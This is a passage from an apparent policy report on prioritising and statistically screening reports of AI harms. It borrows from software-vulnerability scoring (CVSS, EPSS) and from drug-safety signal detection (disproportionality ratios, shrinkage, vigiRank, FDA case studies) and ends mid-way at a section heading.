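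NIST uses even simpler criteria for its own backlog. It gives priority to flaws listed in the KEV Catalog, which it aims to process within one business day, to software used inside the federal government, and to a defined class of critical software, according to AlgeriaTech News' *What NIST actually changed*.

An AI overseer could adapt CISA's questions, for example by asking whether the public can use the system, whether anyone has already been harmed, whether one person could repeat the misuse thousands of times, and how bad the worst plausible result would be. Staff could answer most of these in a few minutes and later use the answers to explain why a report got its deadline. They would still need another way to rank reports with the same answers.

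### How well the rankings work

Researchers judge these tools by three measures. Coverage (sensitivity) is the share of attacked flaws that a rule flags. Efficiency (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged flaws that attackers use. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule flags.

The EPSS figures below come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the CVSS figures come from the company's *Empirical Foundation Model Benchmarks*. Empirical Security helps develop EPSS and sells a competing commercial model, so it has an interest in making CVSS look bad.

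| Rule | Period | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or above | January–May 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| Fix everything with CVSS 9 or above | January–May 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |
| Fix the highest EPSS scores | March 2025 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

EPSS found about the same share of attacked flaws as the first rule, with less than an eighth of the effort. Version 5 came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version raised the ranking score from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1.

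These figures overstate how well EPSS provides early warnings, because they include old flaws that attackers have long been using, and continued use is fairly easy to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's scores from 30 days after publication, left out flaws already in the KEV Catalog, and used each tool to select 5% of the rest. Then they checked which flaws CISA added to the catalogue over the next 180 days.

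| Flaws published | Chosen by each tool | Later added to the catalogue | Found by EPSS | Found by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January–March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Random picking would have found about 2 of the 40, so both tools helped in 2025, and EPSS helped much more. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which was better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that turned out to matter were on neither list. Less than 1% of the flaws picked using EPSS in 2025 ended up in the catalogue, far below the 47% in the company's figures.

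Ties caused much of the trouble for CVSS. It allows 101 different scores, far more than the 14 products of two 1-to-5 ratings, yet thousands of flaws scored exactly 9.8. In 2025 the score alone settled only 241 of the 1,919 places. The researchers gave the other 1,678 to the flaws with a 9.8 that had appeared first. In early 2026 the last place went to a flaw published on February 11. One flaw with the same score, published on March 11, missed the list, and CISA later added it to its catalogue. Any office that ranks with coarse scores should choose its tie-breaking rule deliberately, because that rule may determine how most of its time is spent.

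Scores also depend on who assigns them and when. Most of the CVSS scores in the test came from organisations other than NIST, and without those scores the CVSS list would have included 1 of the 40 flaws instead of 5. For one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, the EPSS probability rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days. Over the same period, NIST's assessment replaced someone else's, which lowered the flaw's CVSS score from 9.9 to 8.8 and took it off the CVSS list. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March 2026. An office that scores a report only once, on arrival, would miss changes like these.

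Even for software flaws, people disagree about the outcomes. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while VulnCheck counted 495 in six months. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) measured the efficiency of EPSS at 4.9%, where an earlier study had found 45.5%. These differences may come largely from which flaws and attacks each team counts.

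### Why AI hazards lack this kind of record

No one can yet test a ranking of AI hazards in this way. A harmful conversation with a chatbot may leave a record only with the company and the user, whereas an attack on software often leaves traces on the victim's network that outsiders can detect. There is also no universal numbering system for AI faults like the one for software flaws, so it is hard to tell whether a harm in September came from a fault reported in March.

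Fixing a problem also makes it harder to learn how dangerous it was. When a company fixes a model that runs on its own servers, the fix reaches every user at once, so nobody finds out what harm the problem would have caused. By contrast, after one organisation repairs a software flaw, attackers can still use it against others that haven't, and researchers can see whether it was dangerous.

The worst hazards are also harder to predict. Empirical Security trained its commercial model on more than 19,000 flaws that attackers had used. A model that predicted AI catastrophes would have no comparable set of past cases, and it might have to forecast years ahead instead of 30 days.

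An AI overseer can still test one part of its score, the probability that a report is true. Staff can often check within days whether a model gives the dangerous answer described in a report, if they can get access to the version concerned. They could write down their probability for each report before investigating it, then compare their guesses with the results. If they gave 100 reports a 20% chance each and only 5 turned out to be true, they would know to lower their estimates for similar reports. Common harms, such as wrong doses, might eventually supply enough cases to test the severity estimates as well, but the severity of the virus report would remain a guess.

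## How drug regulators screen side-effect reports statistically

Priority scores are assigned to reports one at a time. Drug regulators also look for patterns across reports, because a single report rarely shows that a drug caused a side effect. If a patient starts an antidepressant and has severe muscle damage a month later, the cause could be the antidepressant, another drug or an illness. But hundreds of reports of the same damage in patients taking the same drug would be a reason to investigate.

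Regulators also receive too many reports to rely on reading them. In March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, vaccines, medical devices and much of the food supply, said it received about 6 million reports a year. Even when the large reporting systems received only several hundred thousand a year, *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), a guide from the international medical council CIOMS, described manual review of every report as impractical.

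Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to test whether a drug and a type of harm appear together more often than expected from the other reports in the database. Raw counts are hard to interpret because nobody files a report when a drug causes no trouble. Three hundred reports of a rash might mean that a drug is dangerous or just that millions of people take it.

### The two-by-two table

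Suppose a database holds a million reports. Drug X appears in 2,000 of them, liver failure in 5,000, and both in 40. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 (a) | 1,960 (b) | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,960 (c) | 993,040 (d) | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure appears in 2% of the reports about drug X but in only 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. If the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of reports with both would be:

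E = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ total = 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10

The observed number, O, is 40. Regulators use four main measures to compare the two. The thresholds below are the usual ones listed in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, though organisations adjust them.

| Measure | Formula | Usual threshold | Drug X |
|---|---|---|---|
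| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] | At least 2, with 3 or more reports and a chi-square of at least 4 | 4.0, chi-square 88 |
| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a × d) ÷ (b × c) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with 3 or more reports | 4.1, interval 3.0 to 5.6 |
| Information component (IC) | log2[(O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 | 1.9, lower end 1.5 |
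| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | An average over likely values of the true ratio | Lower end of the 90% interval, called EB05, at least 2 | Depends on the whole database |

Chi-square measures how hard it would be to get such a gap by chance. The interval for the reporting odds ratio comes from a formula that Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, set out:

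e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

The information component is a base-2 logarithm, so a value of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many.

A real example comes from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden analyses it, and it held nearly 40 million usable reports at the end of 2024. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, looked up venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. They found 274 reports with both, against 71 expected:

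IC = log2(274.5 ÷ 71.5) = 1.9

The 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.1, well above 0, so the pair gets a flag.

The score describes what people report, which depends on what they notice and think is worth reporting. A score of 4 for drug X would therefore not mean that its users are four times as likely to have liver failure.

### Why small counts are shrunk

A database with thousands of drugs and thousands of kinds of harm contains millions of possible pairs, and the expected count for most of them is far below one report. A couple of coincidental reports can therefore produce a very high ratio of reported to expected cases. If the expected count is 0.1, the chance of getting three or more reports by luck is about 1 in 6,500, so about 150 of every million such pairs would reach three reports that way.

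The two halves in the formula for the information component deal with this. They pull the ratio towards 1, and they pull hardest when there are few reports:

| Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 20.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 28.6 |

Three reports against an expected 0.1 still produce a flag, but only narrowly, because the lower end of the interval is a ratio of about 1.4. With one or two reports, the lower end stays below 1 however small the expected count is, so the formula never flags fewer than three reports.

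The FDA's usual score, EBGM, learns how much to shrink from the database itself. It treats each pair as having an unknown true ratio, λ, and assumes that the number of reports varies randomly around λ × E. Before looking at a particular pair, the program estimates how λ is spread across all pairs, using a mixture of two curves. rOpenSci's *Introduction to pvEBayes* explains that the mixture assumes some pairs are signals and the rest are not. The program then updates that starting guess with the pair's own count:

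EBGM = e^(average of ln λ, given the observed count)

An FDA white paper shows that shrinkage can reduce a plain ratio of 10,000 to a score close to 1 when the ratio is based on a single report. A pair with four reports can get a clear flag much more easily. The agency also calculates expected counts within groups of similar patients, and it watches EB05, a more cautious estimate, rather than the score itself.

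A drawback of shrinkage is that when a new drug really does cause a rare injury, the first one or two reports will not trigger a flag. Regulators have to notice those reports by reading them.

### What happens to a flagged pair

Specialists call a flagged drug-reaction pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and they don't treat it as a safety signal until someone has reviewed it. The reviewer first checks whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction, in which case the finding is usually not new. If the reaction isn't listed, the reviewer reads the reports to see whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and returned when they started again. The reviewer also checks whether another illness or drug would explain the harm better.

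A few good reports can matter more than the statistics. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to light in people taking montelukast, an asthma drug, fewer than the 37 expected, so a statistical screen would not flag the combination. The Uppsala centre nonetheless declared it a signal in 2009, based on 16 cases from eight countries. In 15 of them, montelukast was the only suspected drug. In four, the problem went away when the patient stopped taking it, and in two of those it came back when the patient resumed.

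If the reports look convincing, the regulator looks at evidence outside the database, such as clinical trials and insurance records. It may then change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug, order a study or take the drug off the market. It may also conclude that the drug didn't cause the reported harm.

### The FDA's public list

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals that its staff have found in the reports. The agency's page *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a listing means only that an evaluation has begun. The entry stays up until the FDA takes action or decides none is needed.

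The list gives outsiders a rare chance to see how often a regulator's suspicions lead to action. The FDA's list for July to September 2023 has 20 entries. By March 2026, in 16 cases at least some of the drugs concerned had a new warning or a label change. The FDA had closed two other cases without action, and two were still open. One of the 16 led to the FDA's strongest type of warning, about cancers that appeared after treatment with a group of cell therapies.

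That high success rate is due as much to the FDA's experts as to its software. Staff had already removed the weak candidates before the FDA published the list, and nobody publishes how many there were. A label change also doesn't prove that the drug caused the side effect, since a regulator can add a warning out of caution.

The process is slow. Ocrelizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, got a label warning about liver injury in August 2025, about two years after the FDA listed the drug. Of the 20 entries on the FDA's list for January to March 2026, 18 were still under evaluation in early June.

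### One database instead of seven

Until 2026, the FDA kept its reports in seven databases. Drug reports went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), while vaccines, devices, food, tobacco and animal products had separate systems. Running all seven cost about $37 million a year, or roughly $6 per report, not counting the pay of the people who read them.

On March 11, 2026 the agency launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It first covered drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add everything else by the end of May. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. It wants AEMS to accept consumer complaints and whistleblowers' reports, and to use AI to remove private details and digitise paperwork. The launch did not change what companies have to submit, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized*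 (2026).

The public can now see reports as they arrive instead of once a quarter, which makes it easier both to spot problems early and to raise false alarms. Fusaroli and colleagues complain of a rapid increase in studies that download public reports, run a disproportionality analysis and draw conclusions about cause from that alone.

A merged database is convenient to search, but it can distort the statistics if analysts compare a drug with everything in it. Suppose someone adds a million reports about pacemakers and pet food to the invented database above, and none of them mentions drug X or liver failure. The expected count for the pair falls from 10 to 5, and the ratio doubles from 4 to 8, without any new evidence about the drug. Specialists call this background dilution, and analysts can avoid it by comparing drugs only with other drugs.

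### How often the flags are right

The FDA's screening software alone picked up the first sign that one brand of flu vaccine was linked to fever-related seizures in young children during the 2010–11 season. The agency also says that data mining could have detected fractures in the wires of an implanted heart device in March 2006, ten months before traditional methods did. That second claim comes from a retrospective analysis, which is easier than detecting a problem when nobody knows which of thousands of pairs of product and reported problem to look at.

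Studies that measure performance across many drugs give wildly different answers, mainly because they count different things as success:

| Study | What counted as a correct flag | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholl and colleagues, Dutch reports to 2017 | The reaction was already in the product information | 60–87% | 93–100% |
| Haguinet and colleagues, US reports from 2015 to 2019 | The FDA label added the reaction later | 50% | 16% |
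| Caster and colleagues, VigiBase from 2009 to 2013 | Experts declared a new signal after review | Not measured | 1.2% |

The Dutch study got excellent figures on an easy test. By the study's numbers, about 2,900 of its 3,247 pairs were already in the product information, so picking pairs at random would have been right nearly nine times in ten. Scholl and colleagues acknowledge that product information is an imperfect standard. It is particularly poor for judging a screen meant to find reactions that nobody has listed yet.

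*Bayesian dynamic borrowing considering semantic similarity between outcomes for disproportionality analysis* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic test, checking whether the information component flagged reactions to 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016 before those reactions were added to the label. It flagged half of the reactions that were later added. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that were correct, was 16%, a modest improvement on the roughly 9% expected from random picks. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test could count a reaction that was on the label from the start as a false alarm.

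The researchers also cite an earlier comparison across several databases, in which the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of measure. An office deciding between the four measures above should probably spend its time on setting the threshold instead.

### Adding the quality of the reports

Disproportionality analysis gives every report the same weight, whether it is a doctor's full case history or a single line with no dates. The Uppsala centre built a tool called vigiRank to do better. It scores each pair of drug and reaction on five things:

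- whether the pair is disproportionately reported
- how many of the reports are nearly complete
- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of what happened
- how many countries have more reports of the pair than expected

The completeness score starts at 1 and falls with each missing item. A report loses 50% if it doesn't show how long after taking the drug the reaction began, 30% each for a missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment, and 10% for each of five less important items (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026, *Vigi4Eudra-score*). The penalties multiply, so a report with no dates and no age scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. When the researchers applied an adapted version to about 15,000 European reports, the averages for four groups ranged from 0.41 to 0.59, well below the 0.8 at which a report counts as well documented. A complete report can still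 be wrong, but a reviewer can do little with one that lacks dates.

vigiRank combines its five ingredients into an estimated probability that the pair is an emerging signal. The maximum is 0.34. A pair that is disproportionately reported and has nothing else in its favour gets 0.023.

Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, tested it in the centre's daily work. In May 2014 staff scored pairs that involved new drugs and serious reactions, with at most 30 reports each from at least two countries. They worked down from the highest score and sent promising pairs to clinical experts. The researchers then compared the results with the centre's records from 2009 to 2013, when it had used disproportionality alone on similar pairs:

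| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth review | 18 | 215 |
| Declared signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |
| In-depth reviews per signal | 3 | 11 |

vigiRank's main attraction is that it saves expert time. In-depth reviews take the most of that time, and with vigiRank a third of them produced a signal, compared with about one in 11 before.

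The evidence is still weaker than the table suggests. The two methods were not tested on the same pairs, because one group came from 2014 and the other from the five years before. Between the two periods, the centre had reorganised its initial assessments, brought in a larger and more varied group of assessors, and changed some of the doctors who approved cases for in-depth review. Caster and colleagues argue that these changes would mainly affect which pairs went to the experts, whereas the improvement came from what the experts decided afterwards. That is reasonable, but choosing more strictly which pairs to send would also raise the experts' success rate.

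The two methods also differed in how staff chose which pairs to assess. Under the old system, staff assessed pairs when they first crossed a threshold, whereas with vigiRank they started at the top of a ranking and stopped after 194. Some of the gain may therefore come from taking the best candidates first, which the centre could also have done with the old score. If the experts had rejected just one of the six signals, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

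The study doesn't show how many real signals vigiRank missed, because nobody assessed the pairs further down the list. A fairer test would run both methods on the same month's data and hide from the reviewers which method had chosen each pair. The researchers call for independent verification.

### Finding signals earlier

Pooling reports that describe nearly the same reaction in different words can help find a signal sooner. Reporting systems code each reaction with a standard term, and the usual statistics treat "mouth ulceration" and "aphthous ulcer" as unrelated. If a drug has two reports of each, neither term reaches the minimum of three.

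The method of Haguinet and colleagues, most of whom work for the drug company GSK, uses data on similar side-effect terms when assessing each one. Software rates how close two terms are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and the closest terms count the most. Aphthous ulcer and mouth ulceration, for example, score 0.96. The method also gives some weight to an assumption of no effect, which limits the error when similar terms are misleading. For one drug, it flagged mouth ulceration about two and a half years before the ordinary information component did.

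Across the 69 drugs, sensitivity rose from 50.1% to 57.0%, and detection came more than five months earlier on average. That average partly depends on the researchers' assumption that when only one method caught a reaction, the other caught it in early 2020, just after the data ended. When both methods caught a reaction, they did so in the same quarter 70% of the time.

As sensitivity rose, specificity fell from 74.9% to 67.6% and positive predictive value from 16.1% to 14.5%. The change identified 162 more real reactions but added about 1,750 false alarms, or about 11 for each extra reaction found. A well-staffed regulator might readily accept that ratio for a new drug that millions of people are about to take, but an office with a backlog might not, although it could raise the threshold and keep some of the benefit.

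Pooling terms can also worsen results if the groups are too broad. When the researchers gave equal weight to every term in the same official category, the method did worse than their similarity-based version on every measure. Meningitis, for example, was obscured by pneumonia and the common cold, which are in the same category. *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) takes a related approach and reports better results than an older version of the FDA's method, in simulations and on data from Italy's Veneto region.

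### Why real dangers go unflagged

Doctors and patients report only a fraction of side effects. If that fraction were the same for every drug and side effect, the ratios would not change, but there might be too few reports to trigger a flag. For example, if people had filed only a twentieth of the reports in the invented database, there would be 2 reports of liver failure with drug X against 0.5 expected. The ratio would still be 4, but the pair would fall below the three-report minimum.

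People are least likely to suspect a drug when it causes an illness that is already common. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, and a doctor who sees a heart attack in an older patient has no particular reason to blame a painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a clinical trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo.

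A drug that causes a rare disease can be much easier to catch than one that causes many more cases of a common disease. Suppose 100,000 patients would normally have 1,000 heart attacks a year, and a drug doubles that to 2,000. If doctors report 1% of them, the regulator gets 20 reports, and nothing in any single report shows whether the drug caused that heart attack. Now suppose another drug causes 20 cases of a liver disease that normally strikes one person in a million. Doctors would find those cases baffling and report many of them, and even a handful would stand out, although the first drug caused 50 times as many cases.

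A drug that accounts for many reports of a side effect can also hide that side effect in other drugs, which is called masking. Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all VigiBase reports of it. Those reports raise the expected count for every other drug. In 2003 VigiBase had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine, fewer than the 23 expected, so it did not look like a side effect of the drug. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin cases, 14 reports remained against 6 expected, enough to flag venlafaxine. Without that adjustment, the drug was not flagged until 2010.

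### Why harmless drugs get flagged

Shrinkage reduces false signals caused by chance, but it does not correct for biased reporting. In 1998 a fraudulent paper, since retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Up to that year, VigiBase had one report of autism after the vaccine. In 1999 it had 42, when 0.4 were expected. The ratio of observed to expected reports is still 47 after shrinkage, although the vaccine does not cause autism. The publicity also led people to report autism after other vaccines.

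Duplicates do the most damage when counts are low. If a patient, a doctor and the manufacturer all report the same case, and the software fails to match the reports, one event becomes three. With 0.1 expected, that is enough for a flag. Lawsuits can have a similar effect on a larger scale, as in one of the following examples from Fusaroli and colleagues:

| Drug and reported event | Observed / expected at first | After a closer look | Likely explanation |
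|---|---|---|---|
| Docetaxel (cancer) and loss of pleasure | 886 / 101 | 67 / 97 without the cluster | Most reports listed the same seven complaints, probably because of one lawsuit |
| Insulin and stroke | 167 / 114 | 81 / 166 among people with diabetes | Diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke |
| Hydrochlorothiazide (blood pressure) and cough | 512 / 455 | 322 / 331 without reports that mention ACE inhibitors | Patients often take it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause coughs |
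| Lanadelumab and hereditary angioedema | 1,707 / 0.6 | No recalculation needed | The drug treats this disease, and reports listed the disease as a side effect |

The angioedema pair has by far the highest ratio of the four, so an office that reviewed the highest ratios first would start with it, even though anyone who knows what the drug is for could dismiss it in seconds.

Analysts can correct for many of these problems by comparing like with like, as in the insulin example, but a reasonable correction can also hide a real danger. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, is known to harm the heart. VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. If an analyst keeps only the serious reports, there are 261 against 291 expected, and heart failure is no longer flagged. Reports about cancer patients tend to count as serious whatever the complaint, so the filter keeps a larger share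 of unrelated reports for this drug than for others. Heart failure is also more common among the serious reports used for comparison. An overseer that filters for severity before looking for patterns could make the same mistake.

### Weight-loss drugs and suicidal thoughts

The FDA's 2023 list included a suspicion that turned out to be unfounded. GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, after reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking them, the FDA began to investigate. The same quarterly list linked the drugs to hair loss and to aspiration, in which stomach contents get into the lungs, for example during an operation. HealthDay's *New Side Effects Reported for GLP-1 RA Weight-Loss Drugs* gives the number of reports through that September for the two best-known active ingredients. The outcomes come from the FDA:

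| Suspected effect | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hair loss | At least 422 | Added to the labels of nine products |
| Suicidal thoughts or suicide | 201 | No increased risk found |
| Aspiration | 18 | Warning added to labels, and a clinical trial ordered |

The effect with the fewest reports led to the strongest action, while 201 reports of something much more frightening came to nothing.

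Reading the reports could not settle the question about suicide because, as the FDA (2024) explained, many contained little information and other factors could have caused the events. People with obesity or diabetes may be depressed for reasons unrelated to their medicine. Publicity may also have prompted some reports, and the weight-loss versions already carried a warning about suicidal thoughts, based on the FDA's experience with older weight-loss drugs. Early reviews of clinical trials found no link, but so few trial patients had suicidal thoughts that the agency could not rule out a small risk.

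It therefore did two larger studies. One pooled 91 trials covering 107,910 patients and found no more suicidal thoughts or behaviour among people on the drugs than among people on a placebo. The other used insurance records to compare about 1.2 million people who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.1 million who had started a different diabetes drug. It found no increase in deliberate self-harm. Insurance records would miss suicidal thoughts that a patient never mentioned to a doctor, but the trials help fill that gap.

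In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it. Two months later, the agency's public list still described the signal as under evaluation.

The investigation had taken two and a half years. The FDA was right to investigate, because the harm would have been grave and millions of people were taking the drugs. It could reach an answer only because it had placebo-controlled trials and the medical records of more than two million people, neither of which came from the reporting system.

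## Statistical and automated screening of AI reports

An AI overseer could copy the drug regulators' test by treating a model version as the drug and a type of harm as the side effect. Suppose an overseer holds 6,000 reports, of which 400 are about model A, and wants to know whether model A stands out for dangerous medical advice. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Dangerous medical advice | All other harms | Total |
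|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other models | 30 | 5,570 | 5,600 |
| Total | 42 | 5,958 | 6,000 |

Proportional reporting ratio = (12 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 ÷ 5,600) = 5.6

That is well above the usual threshold of 2, so someone should read the 12 reports. But the ratio means little unless five things are true:

- The reports name the right model and version.
- Different coders put the same harm in the same category.
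- There are enough reports of each harm for each model.
- People are about equally likely to report the same fault in different models.
- The 12 reports describe 12 separate events.

Drug regulators struggle with the last two as well. The first three are much harder for AI.

### Models that change every few weeks

People who use an AI app often don't know which model it runs on, whereas patients can read a drug's name on the packet. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that uses GPT-4. A reporting form could ask for the app's name and the time of the conversation, and the company could then look up the model version.

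Developers also replace model versions quickly. Suppose model A's 400 reports cover eight versions, with 50 reports each. If all eight share the fault, the 12 reports of dangerous advice come to one or two per version, and no version reaches the usual minimum of three. Pooling the versions solves that problem but can hide a fault that only one version has. If one version has 3 reports of dangerous advice and the other seven have none, that version's ratio is 11, while the family's ratio is only 1.4. An overseer should therefore test both the family and each version, and accept that more tests will produce more false alarms.

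Public data on AI incidents are too sparse for much statistical screening. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Sorting those by 50 models and 24 types of harm would leave about one incident per combination. By comparison, the drug regulators' global database has 44 million reports.

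### Putting harms in the same categories

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates existing coding schemes for AI incidents into those that classify why an incident happened and those that classify what harm it caused. The ratio needs the second kind, because a patient who got a dangerous dose knows what happened long before anyone knows why. Investigators can add the cause later.

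Coding errors can hide a real pattern. For example, if coders wrongly apply the label "dangerous medical advice" to 2% of the reports about other harms, they add about 8 reports for model A and 111 for the other models. The ratio then falls from 5.6 to just under 2, which is too low for a flag.

People disagree about how to classify AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to judge whether incidents involved injuries or damage from self-driving cars, and four to judge incidents about chatbots and self-harm. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa across pairs of people was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots.

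Practice helps raters agree. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge whether drugs had caused reported side effects. The experts missed their agreement target in the first practice round and discussed their differences. Their agreement then reached 0.64 in a second round and, on a similar scale, 0.76 in the main study. People who code AI reports could practice the same way on a few dozen shared cases before they start work.

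Classification schemes soon become incomplete. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) sorted the measures that organisations took after AI incidents, and 9,629 of its 23,994 labels (40%) fell outside the existing subcategories. When an overseer adds a category, it also has to recode its old reports, or the harm will seem to have begun when the category was added.

### What a news story does to the ratio

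Suppose a journalist writes about one of the 12 people who got dangerous advice from model A, and 40 readers each send the overseer a copy of that person's report. Model A now has 52 such reports out of 440:

(52 ÷ 440) ÷ (30 ÷ 5,600) = 22

The ratio has almost quadrupled, although the overseer has learned nothing new. Shrinkage doesn't fix this, because 52 is not a small count. The shrunk ratio still rises from 3.8 to 8.1.

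Something similar happens in real data. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news-based monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. The monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so it may count later coverage of an old case as a new event. *Assessing Several Non-Traditional Data Sources for Value in Aviation Safety* (Oza, Stephens and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports a jump in pilots' blog posts the day after an incident.

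Software can look for duplicate reports, but people can't check every possible match, since 6,000 reports form about 18 million pairs. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for the global drug database. The method compares only reports that share a drug and a broad type of reaction. It then scores how well they match on details such as age, sex and dates, and gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than on a common one.

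| Method | Share of suggested matches that were real | Share of known duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| New method, vaccine reports | 92% | 80–85% |
| New method, drug reports | 54% | 40–86% |
| Previous method | 41% | 24–53% |

If software automatically merged drug reports with 54% precision, almost half of the merges would combine reports about different patients. AI reports may be even harder to match, because a complaint about a chatbot often lacks an age, a list of medicines or a date of onset.

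One faulty AI update can give thousands of people nearly the same bad answer, so 40 similar reports may come from 40 victims. Deleting 39 of them as duplicates would destroy the evidence of how far the harm had spread. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists how to count repeated failures as an unsolved question. An overseer can link similar reports instead of deleting them, and calculate the ratio twice, once with all reports and once with one report per event. If only the first ratio is high, staff should look for a news story or a campaign before they look for a fault.

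### Hazards that no count can reveal

Counting reports works for harms that recur. But a model may help someone build a biological weapon just once, and the only warning may be a single report from an employee who saw a worrying test result. A ratio based on report counts will not flag a single report, so someone has to read and understand it.

Counts also lag behind new kinds of attack. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a survey of about 29 security practitioners with a collection of 6,639 incidents. The practitioners ranked "persistent memory poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts what an AI system remembers between sessions, 4th out of 20 risks, but it ranked 16th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson think the public record doesn't yet reflect the threat. The practitioners may also overrate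 the danger, but an overseer that relied only on counts would have almost no evidence for judging either explanation.

### What developers can test that regulators can't

Drug regulators compare shares of reports because they don't know how many people took each drug. When AI developers run their own models, they know how many conversations took place, so they can use a better measure, the rate of reports per conversation.

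The number of harmful conversations can rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American chatbot conversations in which the AI encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support about self-harm or suicidal thoughts rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from 60% to about a third. These are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the researchers gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use had grown while the risk per conversation had fallen. A company with logs could be much more certain about its own product.

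Take an invented company that has long received about 2 reports of dangerous medical advice per million conversations. It releases a new version, and in the first week users have 12 million conversations and send 38 such reports. At the old rate, the company would expect 24. If reports arrive independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting 38 or more is:

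1 − Σ (e^−24 × 24^i ÷ i!), summed from i = 0 to 37, ≈ 0.5%

That is about 1 in 200, which is good evidence that something changed. But if the company runs the same test on 50 types of harm every week, chance alone will produce a result this extreme about once a month. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would produce far fewer false alarms, and it would take only three more reports to trigger an alarm (41 instead of 38).

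The test can't show that the new version caused the rise. The release may have attracted more patients, in which case the company should count medical conversations instead of all conversations. The release may also have moved the report button to a more visible place.

### Catching a small rise that lasts

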